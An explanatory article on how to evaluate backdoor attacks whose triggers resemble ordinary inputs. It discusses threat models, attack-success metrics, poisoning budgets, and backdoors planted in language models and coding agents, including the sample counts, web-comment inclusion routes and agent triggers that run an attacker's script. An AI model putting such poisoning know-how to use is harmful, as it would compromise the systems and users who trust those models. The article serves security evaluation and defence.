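# Evaluating backdoor attacks whose trigger looks like a legitimate input: threat models and test protocols

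## What a backdoor key is and what an evaluation must show

A backdoor attack on a machine-learning model plants a hidden rule in the model, usually by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret signal that the attacker chose, the model produces the output the attacker wants. This signal is called the backdoor key, or trigger, and it can be a patch of coloured pixels, a rare string of characters, a pair of glasses or an ordinary file path. The term "backdoor" comes from conventional computer security, where it means code that lets in anyone who types a particular password.

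Suppose a company replaces its staff badges with a face recognition camera at the door. The camera's software is a classifier, which assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Here the inputs are photographs and the labels are employees' names. The classifier learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers label many photographs with the right names, then run a training procedure that repeatedly compares the classifier's answers with those names and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. The classifier can learn any pattern that helps predict the names, including patterns the developers didn't want it to learn.

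Now suppose that someone on the data-collection team adds a few dozen photographs of various people, all wearing the same purple sunglasses, and labels every one with the name of an employee who has access to most of the building. These photographs are poisoning samples, which are labelled inputs (or, for a language model, documents) that an attacker adds to the training data to plant the backdoor. The employee's name is the target label, the output the attacker wants whenever the key is present. The same sunglasses appear on many different faces, so the simplest rule that fits the poisoning samples links these sunglasses to this employee. The training data still contains the genuine photographs of the employee and everyone else, and the model still recognises people correctly. Later the attacker puts on the sunglasses, the model outputs the employee's name, and the door opens.

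Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried this on a face-recognition network trained to recognize 1,283 people from around 600,000 images. With sunglasses digitally pasted onto faces, 57 poisoning samples gave the attacker a success rate of about 90%. Those samples are only about one in ten thousand of all the training images, but for a target with the average number of images, about 470, they make up around a ninth of the images labeled as that person.

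### The formal definition

Chen and colleagues describe the attacker by three things: a target label, a key k, and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of inputs, written Σ(k). The members of Σ(k) are the backdoor instances, the inputs that the attacker will actually show to the trained model. If f is the model and t the target label, the attacker wants the probability

Pr( f(x) = t ), for x in Σ(k),

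to be high, for instance above 90%, while the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs stays where it would have been without the attack.

Σ is easy to overlook, but much of the difficulty of evaluation lies in defining it. A face-recognition model takes photographs as input, so if the key is a pair of sunglasses, someone has to specify which photographs count as carrying it. Σ(k) might be every photograph of a human face wearing that pair. When the key is a single photograph of the attacker, Chen and colleagues let Σ(k) contain that photograph and all copies in which each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 5. This second set is far narrower, so a 100% success rate on it is a much smaller achievement than the same rate on the first.

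Σ(k) contains the inputs that the attacker intends the model to assign to the target label, but the set that the trained model assigns to that label may differ. The model may not assign the label to some inputs in Σ(k), such as faces photographed from the side, and may assign it to inputs outside Σ(k), such as a photo of a colleague wearing sunglasses.

### Three measures, on invented numbers

Attack success rate is the share of backdoor instances that produce the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without the key. The wrong-key rate is the share of inputs carrying some other key that produce the attacker's chosen output. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, gives only the first two as the general metrics, and many evaluations report only those.

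The table shows invented counts for the door camera. The evaluator trains the clean model in the same way, but without poisoning samples.

| Test photographs | Total | What counts | Poisoned model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no key | 1,000 | correct name | 975 | 978 |
| Other people in the attacker's sunglasses | 200 | target employee's name | 184 | 24 |
| Other people in different glasses | 300 | target employee's name | 9 | 5 |

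The attack success rate is 92% (184/200). Clean accuracy is 97.5% (975/1,000), compared with 97.8% for the clean model. The wrong-key rate is 3% (9/300). The clean model already identifies 24 of the 200 people wearing the attacker's sunglasses (12%) as the target, so the poisoning accounts for at most 80 of the 92 percentage points.

The words "other people" matter in the last two rows because correctly recognised photographs of the target would inflate the rates. Suppose the batch with different glasses had also included ten photographs of the target employee, all correctly recognised. The wrong-key rate would roughly double, from 9 out of 300 (3%) to 19 out of 310 (6.1%). To avoid this, Chen and colleagues leave out inputs whose true label is the target when they compute this rate. Attack success rates can be inflated in the same way when there are few labels. In *Backdoor Attacks Against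 Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) worked with ten volunteers and had an attack success rate of 10% with no key, about what ten equally common faces would give.

Confidence thresholds can also change the measured results. Security systems often make no decision when the model's confidence is too low. Chen and colleagues accept a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, and otherwise record "not sure". They drop this threshold for wrong keys, so any prediction of the target label counts, whatever its probability. Both choices make the attack look less successful, which is appropriate when the evaluation is meant to show that the attack is dangerous.

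Clean accuracy is the weakest of the three measures as evidence of anything beyond accuracy on clean inputs. Across ten experiments with a single photograph as the key, Chen and colleagues measured clean accuracy between 97.50% and 97.85% for poisoned models, against 97.83% for the clean one. Their test set has ten images per person, 12,830 in all, so even the largest drop comes to about 42 photographs, which no developer would investigate. The measure also depends on the ordinary test inputs not containing the key, which is a safe assumption for a strange pixel pattern but a doubtful one for sunglasses.

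### Keys that resemble ordinary inputs

Some keys are plainly artificial, such as a small yellow square in the corner of an image or a nonsense syllable in a sentence. Others look like input the system would normally receive. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared one of each. They trained language models as agents that issue commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent download and run an attacker's script. One key was ten half-width full stops in a row, which does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's machine can supply without the attacker's help.

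The second kind of key is convenient for the attacker but causes three problems for the evaluator. The first is that the key can appear by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes the trade-off for text: random words make a more specific key but people are more likely to notice them, while common phrases go unnoticed but also appear in harmless use. The risk depends on the word. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) compares several candidate strings and finds that "cf" does not set off the backdoor on clean inputs, while "here" does so very often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false-trigger rates for keys made of ordinary words, measured on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word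 keys fired falsely in 0.8% to 1.2% of cases, depending on the model, and two-word keys in 0.2% to 0.3%. At a rate of 1%, an assistant that answers 100,000 queries a day would misfire 1,000 times a day.

Ordinary objects also vary in appearance, unlike a digital patch, which is the same every time. Real sunglasses tilt, catch the light and come in near-identical models from other manufacturers. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, planted backdoors with 50 accessories, using the same face collection and one of the same network designs as Chen and colleagues. They then searched a separate set of similar but not identical accessories for ones that would open the backdoor. For 92% of the poisoned networks, they found a substitute that sent more than 80% of faces to the target. This is a worst case, because the search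 looks for the most effective substitute and the best place to put it, and a random passer-by in sunglasses would be less likely to open the backdoor. Even so, the result fits poorly with the 0% wrong-key rate that Chen and colleagues report throughout.

The third difficulty, and the one that most undermines published success rates, is that an ordinary-looking key may already push an unpoisoned model towards the target. Models learn shortcuts from unpoisoned data, such as the association between cows and grass that Reese and colleagues mention. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a normally trained image classifier predict "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 such natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from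 the internet. In one of them, the single word "tomatoes" flips the verdict on 90% of the film reviews in the test. Raj and colleagues found the same problem in face recognition. Their detector flagged a network if any accessory made it identify more than 80% of faces as one person, and at that threshold it flagged half of the clean networks.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example of how a success rate can overstate the effect of poisoning. In one of the attacks it re-examines, the key is a writing style. The attacker rewrites a film review as poetry, and the poisoned model then assigns it the target sentiment. The rewritten reviews receive that sentiment 93% of the time on the poisoned model and 79% of the time on a clean one. An artificial key on the same task scores 100% on the poisoned model and 9%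 on the clean one. The two attacks have similar success rates, but poisoning contributes about 14 percentage points in the first case and 91 in the second. Part of this gap arises because rewriting a review can change its meaning, so that a different answer is correct.

The problem is less serious when the attacker's chosen output is something a clean model would never produce. A face classifier always outputs one of a fixed set of names, so a clean one can output the target label by mistake. The agents tested by Hu and colleagues have no reason to fetch a script from the attacker's address, and the clean models never did so, with or without the key.

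Khaddaj and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the tennis ball example. They argue that, without assumptions about how the data should look, a planted key is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there, so no general method can detect a planted key. This is a problem for a defender who receives a finished model from a stranger. Someone evaluating an attack is in a better position because they planted the backdoor themselves and can train a second model without it.

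### The four claims

A complete evaluation must support four claims: the key works, only the key works, nobody notices, and an attacker with the assumed powers could exist. The list follows from the goals Chen and colleagues set for their attacker. It also addresses a criticism by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, that attack success and clean accuracy alone don't show whether people or software would spot the altered text, whether the text keeps its meaning, or what access the attacker has.

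The key works if the backdoored model has a high attack success rate on members of Σ(k) that were not in its training data, and the clean model has a much lower rate on the same inputs. In the invented table, 92% for the backdoored model and 12% for the clean model would be enough.

A trigger is a key only if nothing else activates the backdoor. If any pair of sunglasses works, the backdoor is no longer the attacker's secret, and the first colleague who wears sunglasses to work will expose it. The wrong-key rate and the rate of false firing on ordinary traffic both measure this.

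The claim that nobody will notice the attack covers more than clean accuracy. Someone may look through the training photographs and see that forty different people share a name and a pair of sunglasses, or a guard standing next to the camera may spot the key. This claim is also hard to meet together with the previous one, because the features that make a key specific tend to make it conspicuous, as Reese and colleagues found with their trigger phrases.

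The last claim concerns what the attacker can do, and a success rate cannot establish it. Wenger and colleagues, who used real objects on real faces, report success above 90% for most of their keys, similar to what Chen and colleagues report for sunglasses pasted onto images. But Wenger's attacker controls 15% to 25% of the training data, while Chen's adds 57 images to 600,000. A single dishonest employee could add 57 images, but supplying a quarter of a company's training photographs would take someone with far more control over how the company collects its data.

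## State what the attacker knows, can reach and can change

An evaluation should begin with a threat model, which is a written description of what the attacker knows, can reach and can change.

Chen and colleagues called their threat model realistic, and by the standards of 2017 it was strict. Much of the earlier work on poisoning let the attacker see the training data and supply a large part of it, 20% for example. In a collection of 600,000 face images, that would mean 120,000 poisoned photographs. Chen and colleagues wanted an attack that one dishonest member of a data-collection team could carry out, so they set these conditions:

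- The attacker doesn't know the design of the network or the values it learns.
- The attacker sees no training data except the poisoning samples they add.
- The attacker adds only a few samples, from about 5 to about 50.
- People don't notice the key, even if they look at the poisoning samples.
- The key works in the physical world, in front of a camera.

An attacker who can't find out which network the company uses has to plan for the one that needs more poisoned samples. With the purple sunglasses, 57 samples were enough for about 90% success on DeepID, which Chen and colleagues trained from scratch. On VGG-Face, where they retrained only the last layer, 115 samples gave 86% and 230 gave 93%. VGG-Face was easier to attack when the key was random noise. Only 11 samples gave nearly 100% success there, while 115, the smallest number they report for DeepID, gave 97%.

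The condition about training data holds, but the setup slightly favors the attacker. The simulated attacker never saw the training images, but the poisoning samples came from a separate part of the same face collection and were cropped and aligned in the same way. An insider would probably have such images, but an outsider who posts photographs online would not.

The last two conditions conflict. To hide the key, Chen and colleagues mixed the sunglasses faintly into the poisoning samples and used them at full strength only on the test images. For real glasses, faint digital edits weren't enough. The attacker also had to add ordinary camera photographs of people wearing the glasses, with the key clearly visible, and for some wearers the attack still fell short of 100% success with 200 samples in total. The physical attack therefore needed a larger budget and a more visible key than the digital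 one, though the visibility may not matter much because glasses on a face are hardly suspicious.

### Attackers who control the training

Two other attacks from the same period assume a far more powerful attacker. In BadNets, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, a customer pays an outside company to train a model and receives one with a backdoor. The company chooses the data and the training settings, and it can check that the backdoor works before delivery. In the Trojaning attack of Liu and colleagues, the attacker starts with a trained model, computes a key pattern that strongly activates particular units, retrains the model to link that pattern to the target, and passes the model on. Chen's insider couldn't compute such a pattern without access to the model.

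Chen and colleagues object that this kind of access is hard to get, and that the backdoor may not survive if the victim retrains the model or switches to another. The objection is fair for a company that trains its own face recogniser. It is weaker when developers start from a model that someone else released, because they download the backdoor with the model and the attacker needs no access to their systems.

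Researchers still use one threat model for quite different attackers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) describes both a poisoned dataset on a public repository and a dishonest company that trains models for others. In both cases it assumes that the attacker can see the training data, add a controlled share of poisoning samples and choose their labels, and that training then runs as usual. These assumptions understate what the company could do, since it also controls training, and they fit the public dataset only if the victim trains on it more or less as published.

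### A checklist for any evaluation

Five items are enough to describe the attacker: the point of entry, knowledge, budget, control over labels, and control over the input when the model is in use. The point of entry comes first because it limits the next three. The table gives typical cases, but real ones may differ.

| Point of entry | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows | Who sets the labels |
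|---|---|---|---|
| Insider on the data team | A few samples | The kind of data, perhaps not the model | The attacker, unless someone checks |
| Published dataset | Anything in the dataset before the victim downloads it | That dataset, but not the victim's model or other data | The attacker |
| Public web | Text or images on pages open to the attacker | Public filtering tools, but not which pages end up in the data | Often nobody for text; other people for many images |
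| Outsourced training | Data, settings and the finished model | Nearly everything | The attacker |
| Released model | The model's internal numbers | The model, but not what the victim does to it later | No labels needed |

A threat model should state what the attacker knows about the model's design and about the steps after poisoning, such as how the victim filters data and whether more training will follow.

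A threat model should give the attacker's *budget* as three figures: the number of poisoning samples, their share of all the training data, and their number relative to the clean examples they compete with. For a classifier, these clean examples are the ones with the target label. For a language model, they are the documents that contain the key.

Evaluations tend to omit the attacker's *control over labels*, though lacking it can rule an attack out. The sunglasses attack labels photographs of other people with the target employee's name. An insider who does the labelling can arrange that, but someone who only uploads photographs can't, because an honest annotator who knows the staff would write the right name or none. The uploader would need what Abad and colleagues call a clean-label attack, which leaves the label correct, rather than a dirty-label attack, which changes it.

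*Control over the input at use* determines how useful a given success rate is to the attacker. At an unattended door, the attacker can turn their head and try again, so a trigger that works one time in five may be enough. If a guard is watching, they may get only one attempt. In the agents of Hu and colleagues, the trigger is an ordinary file path, so the attacker can wait for it to appear.

### Why success rates from different points of entry don't compare

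For an attack to work from start to finish, the poison has to get into the training data, the model has to learn the backdoor, the backdoor has to survive whatever training comes next, and the key has to reach the model. As a rough formula,

P(attack works) = P(poison gets in) × P(model learns it) × P(it survives) × P(key arrives) × attack success rate,

where each factor assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. Most experiments measure the last factor and set several of the others to 1 by design. An experimenter who mixes poison into a dataset has assumed that it gets in. One who tests the model right after poisoning has assumed that nobody trains it further.

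The assumptions are reasonable for some attackers and unrealistic for others. Someone who releases a finished model can test the backdoor first and discard failed attempts, so a 99% success rate at release is unsurprising. The open questions are who will download the model and what they will do to it. An insider gets one try, on a model they may never see, so a 90% success rate for the insider is a much stronger result than 99% for someone releasing a finished model.

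### The budget, worked through

The sunglasses attack shows how much the budget figures can differ. The table uses the totals from Chen and colleagues, about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, an average of 468 each. Its last column estimates the share for a target with the average number of images. The true share depends on the target, because the counts vary widely. For any target, it would be slightly higher than the full image count implies, because some of the 600,000 images were used for testing and making the poison.

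| Poisoning samples | Share of all images | Share of the images under the target's name |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 1% |
| 57 | 0.0095% | 11% |
| 230 | 0.04% | 33% |
| 577 | 0.1% | 55% |
| 1,154 | 0.2% | 71% |

Unlike the middle column, which makes the attack look negligible, the right-hand column is close to what the model learns from. This is because Chen and colleagues trained DeepID on 90 images per person in each pass through the data, however many that person had, to stop people with many photographs from dominating. With 57 poisoning samples, about 10 of the average target's 90 images would carry the key. The least photographed people had around 100 images each, so the same 57 samples would make up 36% of such a person's images, or about 33 of the 90. An evaluation that picks its target at random should therefore report how many clean images that target had.

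A data reviewer's chance of finding a poisoning sample depends on where they look. If they check 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole collection, they have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one of the 57, compared with about 90% if they check 20 images in the target's folder. Every poisoning sample in that folder shows someone else's face, and blending the sunglasses in faintly does not hide that. With 577 samples, more than half of the photographs in the folder would be of other people.

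The figure "under 0.01% of the data" is accurate for the dataset as a whole, but a victim who sorts the data by label would see 11%.

### Language models: a count instead of a percentage

Percentages also mislead when the training data is enormous. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training). They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens, or word pieces, per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. For the two smallest sizes, they also ran versions with half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce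 gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

Poisoning 250 documents was enough at every model size, while 100 was too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the results were much the same. The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

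If an evaluator holds the poisoning rate fixed while the model and its training data grow, the attacker can poison more documents each time. At the size of Souly's documents, 0.1% of the largest model's training text would be about 155,000 documents. Hu and colleagues report 92% success for an agent backdoor at that 0.1% rate, though their models were smaller and the behaviour was harder to learn.

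The figure of 250 may not hold for every backdoor. Producing gibberish is among the simplest backdoor behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They also say they haven't shown a complete attack, because they didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly faded as they continued training on clean text.

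If the key looks like ordinary input, such as a common phrase, the attacker would probably need more than Souly's 250 poisoned documents. Souly's trigger was an artificial string that almost no clean documents contained. A common phrase already appears in many clean documents in the training data, and each of them trains the model to respond to it normally. Poisoning a heavily photographed employee takes more photographs for much the same reason.

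### Getting poison into a web crawl

Souly and colleagues assume that the poisoned documents get into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues study that step for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. The attacker has an ordinary user's access to the web and can run the filtering tools that some developers publish, but can't see or change the training pipeline and doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect.

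The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the stored pages with short question-and-answer texts and ran the pages through the same extraction and filtering steps used to build an open training corpus. The filters removed most of the pages. Only 28.8% passed the rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the pages that remained passed the quality check. Adverts, another way to put text on someone else's page, failed because Common Crawl's stored pages don't include their text.

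To get 250 documents into the corpus at a rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and think automated posting could manage it. The attacker would post fewer comments than that, perhaps 6,500, because most pages have nowhere to put one. But the calculation starts from pages already in the crawl, which the attacker can't identify in advance, and leaves out spam protection. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything on a live site.

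A bigger problem with borrowing the figure of 250 is that it combines the survival rate of one kind of poison with the dose of another. The comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words of fluent English, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long runs of gibberish. Graf and colleagues also found that when developers have a language model rewrite their training text, as some now do, the rewriting removes gibberish attacks but keeps about two-thirds of false claims.

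Their own test of the effect on models didn't involve a key either. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over a rival, and the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, that preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model given the same fine-tuning. So the study gives good evidence that comments can reach a training corpus, but rather little evidence that a backdoor planted this way would remain in the finished assistant.

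### Supply chains, and what people have actually done

Poison that enters later has less training to survive. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant or agent, often using datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that other people have published. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) describes how attackers could use this supply chain against coding agents. A poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead an agent to run an attacker's code on the user's machine. These are separate points of entry on the checklist because the victim still does the training with a poisoned dataset, whereas a poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor.

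An attacker who releases a model may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can put a backdoor in a capable agent model. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). This attacker's budget is the number of edited neurons, plus the effort of persuading people to download the model, rather than the number of poisoning samples.

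All of these are demonstrations in which researchers planted the backdoor, in their own models or in simulated conditions. A threat model can cite them as evidence that a route is technically possible. Only incidents can show that attackers use the route, and the most readily available ones involve something else.

Attackers can get malicious files into channels that developers trust. Microsoft describes a worm that stole credentials and spread through more than 400 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, by republishing them with malicious updates. A poisoned model or dataset could reach developers the same way, but the worm was ordinary malicious code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a poisoned model contains no such code and has instead learned a conditional instruction to misbehave when the trigger appears.

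People also try to poison training data on the open web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies 151 data-poisoning actions in online discussions by opponents of AI, and 64 involving tarpits, tools that trap crawlers in endless generated text. One service, Poison Fountain, offers a public feed of poisoned material. Participants disagree about whether these methods work. In 11 threads they claim that the material gets past training-data filters, and in 16 they expect the filters to remove it. Even if it gets through, planting a backdoor is harder than corrupting a model in general, because a backdoor needs a key and a particular output tied to it.

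None of this shows that deployed models are free of backdoors. A well-made backdoor causes no symptoms until someone uses the trigger, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence either way. An evaluator can still define the attacker precisely by stating, for each power on the checklist, whether someone has used it in a real attack, researchers have demonstrated it, or the evaluator has assumed it.

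## Choose the keys and report how they were chosen

After defining the attacker, the evaluator has to choose which keys to test. Many evaluations test only one or two, but the choice can determine whether the attack appears to work. Chen and colleagues ran one version of their attack with two kinds of glasses, using the same number of poisoning samples for each. The success rate was over 90% with one kind and 7% with the other.

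### Two classes of key

An *input-instance key* is one complete input that the model could receive in ordinary use, such as a photograph of the attacker's face. To plant the backdoor, the attacker makes a few slightly noisy copies of the photograph and labels them with the target's name. Chen and colleagues needed only five copies. In all ten experiments, each with a randomly chosen face and target, every backdoor instance they tested produced the target label.

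A *pattern key* is something the attacker can add to many inputs, such as a pair of glasses, a cartoon or a sheet of random noise. Any face wearing the glasses becomes a backdoor instance, so several people can share one key. A pattern key is harder to plant because the model has to respond to the glasses no matter who wears them. Chen and colleagues needed about ten times as many poisoning samples.

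A single-photograph key only has to work on near-copies of one image, so its success rate shouldn't go into the same average as a pattern key's.

### Three ways to add a pattern to an image

The simplest method blends the pattern over the whole image:

new image = α·k + (1−α)·x

Here x is the ordinary image and k is the key pattern, both written as equal-length lists of colour values. The blend ratio α, from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. If a point on the face has the value 200 and the same point in the pattern has the value 50, a blend ratio of 0.2 gives 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so blending can change a value by at most about 5 at a ratio of 0.02 and 51 at a ratio of 0.2.

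Nobody can blend a cartoon over their whole face in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried accessories. Their picture of a pair of glasses has transparent regions. Its opaque pixels replace the face pixels beneath them, and the rest of the face is unchanged.

The third method, the blended accessory, applies the blending formula only where the glasses are opaque. Chen and colleagues used it to make the faint glasses in their poisoning samples. The other two methods are special cases of this one. A picture with no transparent regions is blended over the whole image, and setting α to 1 gives an ordinary accessory.

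An evaluation should print its formula, because the names vary. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks, call the same quantity "transparency", although a higher value in their formula makes the key more visible. They also point out that the published results for two well-known attacks are hard to compare, because the attacks were tested with keys of different shape, size and transparency, on different data and networks.

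### How much the choice matters

The 7% result comes from the blended accessory, with a blend ratio of 0.2 in the poisoning samples. With 57 samples, medium or large purple sunglasses succeeded more than 90% of the time, while large black-framed reading glasses succeeded 7.25% of the time. Medium black frames reached 22.13% with twice as many samples. Chen and colleagues estimate that the black frames needed about ten times as many samples as the sunglasses for the same success, and suggest this is because the sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 samples, every pair they tried passed 90%.

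The black frames did much worse than the other pair only when Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint. When they pasted the glasses on at full strength, 57 samples gave around 90% attack success for medium-sized versions of both. An evaluator who tested only at full strength would have called the two pairs equally good.

The choice of network also matters. Chen and colleagues tested a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise on both DeepID and VGG-Face. The earlier layers of VGG-Face had already been trained on clean photographs of other faces.

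| Pattern | Blend ratio in training / in use | DeepID | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.05 / 0.2 | 99.99% with 1,154 samples | 92.70% with 1,154 samples |
| Random noise | 0.2 / 0.5 | 97.43% with 115 samples | 99.86% with 11 samples |

On VGG-Face, the cartoon pattern needed about a hundred times as many samples as the noise pattern and still did worse. But the noise was four times as strong as the cartoon in training and two and a half times as strong when the attack was used, so the difference in results can't be due to the pattern alone.

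Comparing the two networks is fairer, because the ratios in each row stay the same. Moving to VGG-Face made the cartoon harder to plant and the noise easier. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the earlier training on clean faces. That is plausible, but the network's design and the image size also changed.

These results are from 2017, on networks that are now very old, so we shouldn't expect the exact sample counts to hold for a current face recogniser. But later work has also found that results depend on the key. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers while varying the size, position and colour of a plain square patch. On handwritten digits, white patches in the corners worked and black ones did badly, because the background is already black. On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs whose subjects often sit off-centre, patches in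 the corners mostly failed and patches in the middle worked. Several earlier papers had put their patch in the bottom-right corner, and an evaluator who did the same on TinyImageNet would have concluded that the attack doesn't work.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, isolated the choice of key more cleanly. They attacked classifiers that use a long list of numerical features to label a program as harmless or malicious. The key is a set of 17 features set to chosen values, which the attacker writes into harmless, correctly labelled training examples. Malware with the same values should then pass as harmless. They used the same 17 features throughout and changed only the rule for choosing the values.

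With 1% of the training data poisoned, average attack success ranged from 5.81% to 77.71% depending on the key. The strongest key used rare values, and a standard outlier filter caught all of its poisoning samples. The weakest key looked most like legitimate input because it used values from typical harmless programs. It was also the hardest to filter out, with only 0.04% of its poisoning samples caught.

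However, when the attacker poisoned harmless programs that resembled malware instead of randomly chosen ones, the same rule reached 42.66% and the filter caught none of the samples. These tests edited lists of features rather than working programs, so they show how the classifier responds to a key but not whether an attacker could build that key into real malware.

Text keys have a similar problem. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) planted backdoors in language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The keys most similar to words in that data lost most of their effect, with average success below 20% on a collection of emails. A rare phrase avoids this problem, but rarity doesn't guarantee that a key works well. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, long phrases such as "Ineffable Intrinsic Epiphany" seldom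 triggered the backdoor by accident but could work less well than short rare strings.

### What each selection rule can show

A *random draw* from a defined pool estimates how well an average key works. Chen and colleagues chose their ten face photographs this way, and all ten worked. But if 26% of the faces in the pool made bad keys, ten random draws would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Testing more images per key doesn't reduce this risk, because it only adds information about the same ten keys.

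Chen and colleagues chose their glasses arbitrarily, taking one picture of sunglasses and one of reading glasses from the internet. Testing glasses chosen this way can show that some ordinary glasses work as keys, which was an important finding in 2017, but not how many do.

When a paper states its criteria for choosing keys, the evaluator can see what kind of key works. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven accessories, which they chose by whether each looks natural on a face, whether it sits on or off the face, and its size. The accessory never appears in the poisoning samples. The attacker adds faint, computed noise to correctly labelled photographs of the target. One particular person then puts on the accessory to be taken for the target.

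The table gives the success rates of their strongest method for two pairs of people, with 10% of the target's photographs poisoned. The ratings in the natural-looking column are Dao and colleagues' own.

| Accessory | Natural-looking? | Size | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face mask | No | Big | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Fake beard | Yes | Medium | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | Yes | Medium | 62.8% | 19.7% |
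| Sunglasses | No | Big | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Earrings | Yes | Small | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | Yes | Medium | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Sticker | No | Small | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| *Average* | | | *41.9%* | *38.3%* |

The best accessory differs between the two pairs, and the sticker goes from useless for one to second best for the other. Dao and colleagues argue that an accessory works well if it hides the features the model uses to recognise the wearer, or if it resembles something in the target's photographs. Both depend on the people involved, so a ranking of accessories from one pair is weak evidence about the ranking for another. Some of the figures are also unstable. The hat's 19.7%, for example, has a standard deviation of 28 points.

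With *optimisation by the attacker*, a capable attacker searches for the best key they can find. Pang and colleagues distinguish attacks that fix the key in advance, attacks that fix its shape and position but compute the pattern, and attacks that compute the key and the backdoored model together. They find that computing them together makes the attack stronger and harder to detect, and that a single-pixel key often gives over 95% success. But an insider who only adds photographs cannot optimise jointly, and a computed pattern is unlikely to look like something an optician would sell.

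An attacker who is limited to ordinary objects can still optimise by trying many and keeping the best. If a share p of the candidates work and the attacker can test m of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p at 20% and seven candidates, that is 79%.

The threat model determines whether the average or the best key is the right figure. For Dao and colleagues' two pairs, an attacker who can test every accessory before releasing the model would get 94% and 98%, while an insider who has to choose in advance should expect results closer to the averages of 42% and 38%.

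The insider could practise on a substitute model, but the results might mislead them. For one pair of people, noise that Dao and colleagues computed on one network worked 99.7% of the time on another network of the same design, but only 1.7% of the time on a network of a different design. That experiment didn't test the choice of accessory, but I see no reason to assume that it would transfer much better than the noise did.

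### Is the key really hard to notice?

Chen and colleagues say that faint glasses and faint noise are hard for people to notice. They support this with example images but didn't show them to test subjects, so the claim rests on their own judgement and the reader's.

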